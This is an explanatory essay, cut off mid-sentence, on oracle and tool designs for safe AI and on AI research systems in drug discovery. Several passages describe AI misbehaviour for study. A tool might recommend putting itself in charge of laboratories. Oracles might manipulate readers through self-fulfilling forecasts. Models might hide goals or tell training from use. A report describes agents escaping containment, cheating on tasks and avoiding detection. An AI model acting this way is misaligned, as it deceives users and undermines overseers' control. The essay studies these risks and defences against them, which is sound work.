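In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong accepted Karnofsky's definitions and looked at what a very capable tool would produce. In his example, someone asks a tool to prevent human suffering and gets a long list that begins with many ways of killing everyone. Even this list would be useful, because people could correct the goal and ask again. But the best plans probably wouldn't have such plain descriptions. They would be steps such as running a certain program, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and nobody could tell from the steps what the result would be.

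The readers would therefore depend on the tool's summary, and someone would have to define a good summary. Suppose a summary counts as good if people later agree that it was. A plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as "cure all humans", could fully meet this criterion, since the victims could be made to agree. A more objective criterion would have the same weakness as any other incomplete objective. For instance, if the criterion didn't mention patients' independence, a summary could leave out that the plan would end their independence. Armstrong concludes that the criterion for summaries replaces the goal that the tool was supposed to do without.

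People can't easily find a good criterion by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. Armstrong thinks practising on small problems and making spot checks would help only a little.

He also points out that people can stop a plan halfway. This rules out crude plans, such as killing people one at a time, because someone would notice after the second death. The plans most likely to succeed are therefore the ones nobody will want to stop until it is too late. In a later post, *Tools want to become agents*, he adds that the tool itself may be its owner's most effective resource, so a tool asked for the best way to cure Parkinson's might recommend putting itself in charge of the laboratories.

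Some readers objected that Armstrong had assumed a tool whose reasoning nobody could inspect and which ranked its reports by their effect on the reader. The discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* gives an example of the second assumption. A system tells a sick man that he will soon die in terrible pain and that the report is 99.999% reliable. He kills himself in horror, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The reply is that a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents it, so it wouldn't search for wording that made the answer succeed.

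That separation would help a great deal, but today's language models don't have it. Presentation can matter a lot, as the study of 46 doctors and cited sources showed. Armstrong is right that a summary needs its own measure of success. But he makes the problem sound worse than it would be in medicine, because he imagines people accepting or rejecting one enormous plan based on its summary. A plan for a new drug has to go through animal tests and several trials, and those results don't depend on how well the system described the plan.

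### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Even a safe tool might lose out to systems that act. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues this in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is economic. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can at most double its speed while that wait remains, so its owner has a strong reason to remove the human.

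In drug research, the size of this effect depends on the stage. Suppose a program takes one second to evaluate a molecule on a computer and a chemist takes a minute to approve each one. Removing the chemist makes the search 61 times faster. But if doctors spend two weeks reading the plan for a five-year trial, removing them saves less than 1% of the time. The pressure to let a system act is therefore strongest where its actions are quick and happen inside a computer, and weakest where patients are involved.

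Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect learns faster than one that has to accept what it is given. A Parkinson's tool could rank molecules using experiments people had already done, while an agent could order the experiment that would best distinguish between two explanations of the disease. He adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also covers only performance, so it does not establish how much damage an agent does when it acts wrongly.

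Steve Byrnes replied in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that every safe design will face competition from a less safe one, so society will have to agree on a limit. He thought a rule that advanced systems may only put pixels on a screen would be easier to check than a rule about how much impact an agent may have. One commenter answered that people can formally stay in charge while approving everything. Byrnes has since added a note that the post is old, contains some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

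Developments since then mostly support Gwern. Companies compete to sell agents because customers want work done. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument. Byrnes's rule could still work inside one hospital, which can refuse to let a system order drugs even if every competitor allows it.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

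A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its answers, and an ordinary accuracy score may reward it for doing so. Suppose a system forecasts the percentage of patients who will give up a new Parkinson's drug within a year. If nobody reads a forecast, 20% will give it up. A gloomy forecast discourages patients, so if the system publishes a forecast of $x$, the result is

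$$20 + 0.8x.$$

The forecast is wrong by $20 - 0.2x$, which is zero only when $x = 100$. A forecast that every patient will give up the drug therefore gets the best possible score. It comes true because patients read it and give up a useful drug.

This can happen without any plan to mislead. Suppose the developer starts with the honest forecast of 20 and retrains the system each year to predict the latest result. The first forecast produces a result of 36, so the next forecast is 36. That produces a result of 48.8, and forecasting 48.8 produces 59. The forecasts keep rising towards 100, even though the system learns only from accurate data.

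Warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If a system warns that a drug will cause 30 falls in a ward and the nurses prevent all of them, the warning was valuable, but an accuracy score would count it as a large error.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, whose forecasts are scored only when nobody reads them.

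1. People ask about a quantity $F$ that a machine can measure later, such as the percentage of patients who give up a drug.
2. The oracle produces a forecast $o$.
3. A random process decides, with some small probability, to hide the forecast. This is an erasure, written $E$.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the forecast. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the forecast against it.
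5. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as $-(F-o)^2$, a relative of the Brier score for confidence. The forecast can't affect the reward by affecting its readers, because there are no readers whenever the reward counts. The best forecast is therefore the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads it. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the scores in the drug example are:

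| Forecast | Result if patients read it | Score if everyone reads it | Average score with the counterfactual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | −256 | 0 |
| 60 | 68 | −64 | −16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −64 |

The oracle scores best by forecasting 100 under the ordinary score and 20 under the counterfactual design. The forecast of 20 will still be wrong if patients read it, because 36% of them will then give up the drug. The oracle predicts what would happen without its forecast, so readers have to allow for the forecast's effect themselves.

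Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. Ordinary scoring would have favoured a prediction of 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would have made the company earn 10.5.

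The design's conditions are easy to break. If an erasure occurs and the team asks a second oracle the same question, patients may read the second forecast, and the first oracle then has to predict that forecast's effect. One erasure can cover a round of several questions, with their scores added together, but the reward can't depend on later rounds, or the oracle might gain from manipulating people over a longer period. A participant in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* suggests it may be hard to ensure a trained system optimizes only for its score on the current question.

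Forecasts suit this design because patients will or won't give up the drug whether or not anyone sees the oracle's answer. But if the oracle designs a molecule for a new treatment and an erasure hides it, no chemist can make it and no doctor can test it, so the automatic system has nothing to score. A robotic laboratory could make the unread molecule and give it to patients, but then the system would be acting on people with no human check, which the team wanted to avoid.

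The team could instead ask whether a known treatment works, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. With erasures on 1% of questions, the oracle would receive only one score per hundred questions on average, and each might require a five-year trial. More frequent erasures would provide more training but hide more of the answers people wanted.

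### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people can read every answer, but the oracle must choose each one from a list that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no", which gives the oracle little opportunity to persuade its readers.

A funder with ten candidate drugs for Parkinson's could use it like this. The oracle names one drug, the funder pays for trials of all ten, and the reward depends on where the named drug finishes. If $r(o)$ is its rank and $|L|$ is the number of drugs, the reward is

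$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}.$$

First place earns 1, last place earns 0, and third place out of ten earns $7/9$, or about 0.78. Ten trials would be expensive, so the funder could instead test the oracle's choice and one other drug picked at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested this method for research projects, and *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for safe and useful questions for oracles, repeats the suggestion for choosing among a million AI safety projects.

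The oracle can still influence the outcome, because people know which drug it named. If they give that drug a larger trial and better doctors, it may win for those reasons. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where the best answer stays the best after people hear it. In a drug trial, the funder could help by hiding the oracle's choice from the doctors and patients, much as trials already hide who receives the placebo.

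They also warn against combining oracles carelessly. Five yes-or-no digits can identify one of 32 drugs, and two oracles giving five digits each could identify one of 1,024. But if nobody can score the first half of the answer before seeing the second, the two halves could form a harmful message that neither oracle could have sent alone. The funder should score each answer before asking for the next.

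The low-bandwidth oracle is more useful here than the counterfactual one because it can help with treatments. But a person still has to put the effective treatment on the list, and for a disease with no cure, that treatment may well be one that nobody has thought of.

### Scientist AI

One of the people who entered Armstrong's contest wondered whether the counterfactual oracle was a complicated way to get ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict a fixed set of examples. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is trying to build a safe system from roughly that starting point. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It is unrelated to the research program called The AI Scientist. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic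 backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

In Scientist AI, one part generates theories to explain the data and another uses them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues want the system to help scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and assist research on safer AI. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it can answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world, which resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution.

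Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) detail the two main parts of the training idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The first is to separate facts from claims. An ordinary language model learns to write the kind of sentences that people write, including false and manipulative ones. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record who made each claim and when. The system would then estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the person made it. Only measurements, proofs and similar observations would enter the data as facts.

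The system can learn from a seller's claim without learning to imitate it. Suppose a seller's website claims that a supplement slows Parkinson's, and the system starts with a 1% probability that this is true. If sellers would make the claim 90% of the time for a supplement that worked and 60% of the time for one that didn't, the claim raises the probability only to about 1.5%. If the data also contain a positive trial result, which would occur 80% of the time if the supplement worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, the probability rises to about 20%.

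The second part is that training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its answers. It learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions based on how well they performed in use. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The GPT‑4o update failed this condition because users' reactions affected both its training and its release. Later events can enter a new dataset for a new system, but only as observations. In the example of the abandoned drug, the data could record each published forecast beside its result, so instead of drifting towards 100, a good predictor could learn that forecasts discourage patients.

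The system can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. In symbols,

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(X \mid z),$$

where $X$ is the answer and each $z$ is a possible explanation. If there is a 30% chance that LRRK2 drives the disease in a group of patients, and a drug has a 50% chance of helping if it does and 10% if it doesn't, the overall chance is 22%. A system that answers 40% when asked directly has contradicted itself. Training would penalise such contradictions. The researchers behind *Latent Coherence* (2026) are interested in whether leading language models already avoid them without this training. The check is attractive for medical research because it doesn't require an answer key, though a system can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

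### How strong the safety case is

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a specified serious harm even with a safety check on its answers:

$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same training score, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing one would be at most one in a million.

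These two numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues think $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false judgements that something is safe, which random errors would rarely produce. They think $C$ is small because no training signal favours harmful results. Both reasons are plausible assumptions, but the theorem doesn't prove them. A critic could reply that training produces many complicated abilities nobody asked for, and that a hidden goal might be one of them. Bengio and colleagues discuss this objection.

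The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. For a Parkinson's team, honest mistakes may be the largest danger. Even without any coordination, a single wrong estimate of a safe dose could kill patients in a trial.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves that no training based on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. A system could learn to give the answers people would judge to be true, which may match its honest answers on everything people can check. The two could still differ where people can't check, such as on whether a drug is really keeping brain cells alive. Scientist AI's makers claim only a low probability of failure, so the theorem doesn't refute them, and they say their design only partly solves this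 problem.

By the summer of 2026 the case for Scientist AI was still mostly theoretical. The July paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished method for that step, which would have to work on an enormous quantity of text. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the approach's assumptions. LawZero has also published experiments on existing models. In one, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and often which sentence was affected. Some of these disturbances resemble ones that developers use in training, so a model might be able to tell training from use. This is a good reason to want a safer training method, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

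Gwern's argument applies here too. A predictor that learns from a fixed dataset can suggest a useful experiment, but something else has to run it. LawZero would have separate code, which people can inspect, do the searching and use the tools, while the predictor blocks steps that look too risky. This seems sensible, but much of the usefulness and some of the danger would then come from that code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

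### Assistants that search, run code and act

Most of today's AI assistants are neither oracles nor tools in the strict sense. When asked for a report on Parkinson's treatments, an assistant may run dozens of searches and write a program to compare the trials before it answers. Byrnes counted even a phone call as the act of an agent when he was asked about a voice assistant that could report the weather and call a hospital.

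Karnofsky's distinction now depends largely on permissions. The same language model can list possible experiments in one product and order the materials for them in another. Limiting permissions doesn't undo a model's training, however. Many developers reward models for finishing tasks with tools, so the models learn from the results of their own actions, which Scientist AI's rules forbid. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Such incidents are a reason to limit what a model can do even when the user only wants a report.

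Research systems are moving in the other direction. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, process the results and start again. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a manuscript by the program of that name passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop, although Luo and colleagues' tests are a reason to check the logs behind such papers.

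In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) prefers that scientists choose the experiments while the AI system keeps reviewing its hypotheses and records which results bear on each one. She notes that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A Parkinson's team could reasonably let a system read papers and run code without asking, but require a person's approval before it orders a compound or contacts a patient. That person would be choosing between experiments years before anyone knew whether they led to a cure, and would need some earlier sign of which ones were working.

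## Breaking a cure into steps that can be measured

Drug researchers already use early signs of this kind. Years before anyone can tell whether a drug slows Parkinson's disease, they check whether it binds to a protein, protects cells in a dish and helps sick mice. Each check gives a knowledge system something definite to aim for, but a drug can pass all of them and still fail in patients.

### From a target to a patient

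A drug project usually starts with a biological target, a molecule in the body that researchers think drives the disease. They look for a compound that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals before giving it to people. Early trials in patients often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a brain scan or a blood value that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

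| Step | What researchers score | Time to a result | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological target | Evidence that the molecule drives the disease | Days to search the literature, years to confirm | Whether changing it helps someone who is already ill |
| Compound | How strongly it binds to or blocks the target | Seconds on a computer, weeks in a laboratory | Whether it is safe and reaches the right organ |
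| Cell test | Survival or behaviour of cells in a dish | Days or weeks | The rest of the body |
| Animal test | Movement, surviving brain cells, side effects | Months | Differences between the animal's illness and the human one |
| Surrogate endpoint | A scan or blood value in patients | Months to a couple of years | Whether patients feel better or live longer |
| Patient outcome | Movement, independence, survival | Years | Rare or late harms, and patients unlike those in the trial |

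The protein LRRK2 is an attractive target for Parkinson's drugs because some inherited mutations make it overactive and raise the risk of the disease. But most patients don't have these mutations, so a drug that blocks LRRK2 might help only a minority. A chemist can measure within weeks how strongly a compound blocks the protein. Researchers can then grow nerve cells from a patient's skin cells and count how many survive with the drug. This test doesn't measure whether the drug damages the lungs or gets through the barrier that keeps many drugs out of the brain.

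Mice don't normally get Parkinson's, so researchers often poison the brain cells that the disease destroys in people. A drug that protects a mouse from a few days of poisoning may do nothing against a human disease that develops over decades. The supplement creatine protected mice in such experiments, but a large trial in patients ended early because creatine showed no sign of slowing the disease.

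Surrogate endpoints for Parkinson's disease can worsen while patients' symptoms improve. In a trial of levodopa published in 2004, patients who had taken the drug moved better than those on placebo, even two weeks after treatment stopped. Yet brain scans suggested that they had lost more of the nerve endings that release dopamine, the chemical levodopa replaces. The drug may have altered the scan without harming the cells. A system that optimised the scan results would have rejected levodopa, the most useful drug for Parkinson's.

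Several imperfect tests can be valuable together. Suppose one candidate in 100 would slow Parkinson's, and a cell test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Of every 100 candidates, an average of 0.8 working drugs and 9.9 others pass, so about 7% of the drugs that pass work. Adding an animal test with the same accuracy raises this to 39%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of the cell test. If both tests use the same toxin, a drug that merely neutralises the toxin will pass both, and the second test adds much less.

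### Why protein structure suited a narrow objective

AI's best-known success in biology came from a single early step. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Scientists can read the chain fairly easily, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, as the microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra explains in the Hindustan Times. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain and has now done so for more than 200 million proteins.

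The developers had plenty of known protein structures to learn from. Laboratories had spent decades working them out and adding them to a public database, which held about 170,000 by 2020.

Researchers predicting protein structures also had a contest that was hard to cheat. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP have collected structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so competing teams can't memorise the answers. The teams receive only the proteins' amino acid sequences and submit their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the real structures.

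Everyone in the field also accepted roughly the same score. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If 50% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8, the prediction scores 77.5. This gives partial credit, so a team can tell whether a small change to its program helped. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

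A high score still doesn't show whether a protein causes a disease. For some proteins, it means little even as a measure of how well a program predicted the shape. Alpha-synuclein, which forms clumps in the brains of people with Parkinson's, has no single stable shape when it floats free in a cell, so a program has no single correct structure to find.

### Choosing the right target

Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI now helps chemists make better keys. But according to the Hindustan Times column *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, most drugs that fail in trials do attach to their targets. They fail because acting on those targets doesn't help the patient.

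Mahapatra's two examples show how different these problems are. A faulty version of the protein KRAS can leave a growth signal permanently switched on and cause cancer. The first drug aimed directly at KRAS was approved in 2021, nearly forty years after scientists identified the protein as a target, and it worked for only one form of the fault. Developing a drug took so long because the protein is so smooth that a drug has almost nowhere to attach. Better structure prediction and a faster search through molecules might have helped.

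In Alzheimer's disease, drugmakers could make molecules that bound to their target, but they were unsure it was the right target. Many drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, failed. Newer ones clear it and modestly slow the decline, but don't stop or reverse the disease. Amyloid may be only one of several causes, or doctors may be removing it too late. Drugmakers couldn't find out which explanation is right just by designing a better molecule for clearing amyloid.

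A contest like CASP would be very hard to run for drug targets, because no large collection of right answers exists and checking each new answer may require a trial. A failed trial is also hard to interpret, since the target could be wrong, the dose too low or the patients too ill. Human genetics offers a partial check, which is why the LRRK2 mutations are so useful, but many diseases don't have such clear genetic evidence.

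Without a good way to score new targets, developers have reason to stay with familiar ones. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets and expects AI to increase the crowding. The additional programmes would look like progress by almost any measure of how well their compounds bind.

### The heart drugs that improved the wrong measurement

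The most famous failure of a surrogate endpoint came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation and the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

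CAST compared these two drugs with placebo in 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to keep taking it or to take a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded by the surrogate measure for every patient in the drug group.

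NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |

Patients on the drugs died 2.4 times as often, which meant about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they continued with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to recruit patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. Moricizine didn't save lives either.

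The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs probably also set off some of the fatal rhythms. A doctor treating individual patients could hardly have noticed, because the extra beats went away and the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation when a patient died. Researchers found the harm only when they compared deaths among treated patients with deaths in a placebo group.

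The result applies most directly to patients like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors went too far when they extended the warning to people with quite different heart conditions. Some surrogates are reliable, such as the amount of HIV in the blood. Repeated trials have shown that lowering it improves patients' health, and using it as a measure helped HIV drugs reach people much sooner. No brain scan or blood test has similar evidence behind it as a measure of whether a treatment slows Parkinson's.

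If someone in 1985 had asked an AI system to find the drug that best suppressed extra heartbeats, encainide and flecainide would have been excellent answers. More computing power would not have revealed that these drugs could kill patients, because the deaths weren't yet in any data.

### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal in ordinary language, from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) explain that the system turns the goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria. By default, it looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, new, testable and safe. These default criteria don't include whether a treatment works, because nobody can check that yet.

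Several agents built on the same language model then work on the problem. One writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate to pick each winner. Others combine or rewrite the leading hypotheses and pass on lessons from the debates.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

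$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. One that has risen to 1,400 should beat a new one about 76% of the time. A surprising win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist wrote later had higher ratings than its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system doesn't optimise the rating directly. But it keeps refining the hypotheses that win, which has much the same effect, so a rising rating could mean that the hypotheses are getting better at winning debates. The preference of human experts was less clear. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

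From a list of 2,300 approved drugs, Co-Scientist suggested some that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top suggestions and chose five to test. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It took a much higher dose to affect a line of non-leukaemia cells.

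Binimetinib's results in a dish were excellent, but in an earlier trial the drug by itself had done little for patients with a certain mutation whose leukaemia had come back or resisted many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a reasonable hypothesis. But when the researchers later asked for a detailed clinical analysis, Co-Scientist chose frail patients who had already had many treatments, and who sound a lot like the people the drug had failed to help.

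The researchers also asked for drugs with no previous evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, showed promise. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, but took 180 nanomolar to do the same to non-leukaemia cells. This 18-fold gap suggests that some dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. Halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to treat them would probably also harm the non-leukaemia cells.

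For liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed three types of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small lumps of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. In two days, it also reached an explanation for how some antibiotic-resistance genes spread that matched a research team's unpublished findings. Gottweis and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients. They add that Co-Scientist depends on open-access papers and has little access to reports of failed experiments, so it could recommend a drug that some laboratory has already tried without success.

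These tests used Gemini 2.0, an old model by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. A newer model might well propose better hypotheses, but researchers would still have to wait for the same experiments.

### Robin and its cell test

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, takes only the name of a disease as input. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin went through the following steps.

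1. Robin searched the literature and listed ten processes that might cause the disease.
2. For each one, it described a test in cells that could show whether a drug helped.
3. A judge model compared the ten descriptions in pairs, and Robin adopted the winner.
4. Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might do well in this test, and the judge model ranked them.
5. Human researchers tested the top candidates in the laboratory.
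6. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs.

The third step determined what "treating the disease" would mean for the rest of the project. The winning test measured how well cells at the back of the eye swallow debris, which they do less well in people with the disease, so Robin looked for drugs that made cells swallow more. Robin had suggested using debris from the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were easier to get. Robin was therefore optimising the number of beads a cell swallowed as a proxy for clearing debris, which was itself a proxy for saving sight.

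In the first round, the researchers tested the top five candidates, and a compound called Y-27632 increased swallowing. Robin suggested checking which genes the compound affected. The check showed that the compound had tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells remove fats. In the second round, they tested ten more drugs, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

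The size of ripasudil's effect depends heavily on the analysis. Robin's analysis gave a 7.5-fold increase and a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Researchers have to decide which cells and signals to count, and they can reasonably choose differently. Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, but this won't help if all ten make the same mistake. A difference this large matters because Robin uses its own analysis to choose the next candidates.

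The idea was also closer to existing research than the headlines suggested. Ghareeb and colleagues found that Robin's search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 improved swallowing in human eye cells, but they believe nobody had proposed this kind of drug for the dry form of the disease. Finding a useful fact in one of 551 papers and linking it to an available drug is valuable, even if a specialist could have done it.

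Robin's results later appeared in *Nature*. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse reported a further test in cells taken from human eyes and a second candidate drug, KL001, which works through the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has yet shown that either drug preserves sight. FutureHouse's team told The Scientist that the treatment needs more validation.

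### SAGA and its changing scores

Co-Scientist and Robin rank ideas with a judge model. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, which designs molecules to score well on formulas and changes the formulas when they produce bad molecules. A planner proposes objectives and an implementer turns them into scoring programs. An optimiser then searches for high-scoring designs, and an analyser looks for faults in them before the planner tries again. Scientists can take part in the planning and the analysis, comment only on the analysis, or let SAGA run alone.

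Du and colleagues used it to look for new antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. The first objectives were high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity and a structure unlike existing antibiotics. With these objectives fixed, the optimiser raised predicted activity but produced molecules that made poor drugs, much as one would expect from the theorem on omitted attributes.

When the full system ran on its own, the analyser found that molecules became less drug-like as their predicted activity rose, and that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added one score for stability in the body and another for resemblance to real drugs, and the next molecules were better balanced. Experts later confirmed that the stability score was sound.

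The team then made and tested the 28 best molecules. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth, but only at a high dose and with a helper chemical that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. The most potent of the four was toxic to human cells at the dose it needed. Only one showed little toxicity at its effective dose, and it still needs to become more potent and better at getting into bacteria. One usable starting point from 28 molecules is a respectable result at this stage, though it is still far from being an antibiotic.

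In a second project, SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours avoid the immune system. Three of the designs attached. SAGA's combined score separated these from the designs that didn't (p = 0.03), which no standard computer measure could do alone. Since only three designs succeeded, other researchers should test the score on new designs before relying on it.

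SAGA comes closest to what a person would do with a badly stated goal, which is to look at the results and correct the goal. But it worked from computed properties, before anyone had made the molecules, so it could correct only the faults that showed up in those properties. If a Parkinson's team chose the wrong target, every score could still look good for years. A system that revises its own objectives might also drift towards ones that are easy to satisfy, so it helps that Du and colleagues judged the antibiotics by separate measures that scientists had chosen.

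| System | What people give it | What it optimises | Furthest test of its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | A research goal in plain words | Success in debates between hypotheses | Leukaemia cells and liver organoids |
| Robin | The name of a disease | A judge model's ranking, then results in a cell test | Human eye cells |
| SAGA | Design goals and starting objectives | Scoring formulas that it revises | Bacteria and human cells for antibiotics, a binding test for nanobodies |

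All three stopped at or before the cell test, the third of the six steps from target to patient. Some of the drugs they chose had already been through human trials for other diseases, which could save years of safety testing. But a drug's safety record in glaucoma or melanoma doesn't show that it works for the new disease.

### Can AI cure most diseases in ten years?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that it should be possible to "cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade.

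In November, Mint published replies from several drug company executives. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, called a similar claim from another technology leader "complete BS". He said Vertex had let about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug. George Yancopoulos of Regeneron doesn't expect AI to cut development from 15 years to five. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca said disease and biology are complicated. All three find AI useful as an assistant.

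Leiden's experience is worth taking seriously, but it is one company's account, with no details of what the AI companies tried or when. Some may have used systems that are now well out of date. Neither side is neutral. The executives work in an industry that would look slow and expensive if Amodei were right, and Amodei and Hassabis run companies that raise a lot of money on the promise of AI.

Amodei's best argument concerns the trials themselves. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work. The mathematics supports him up to a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, when patients' results vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, researchers need roughly

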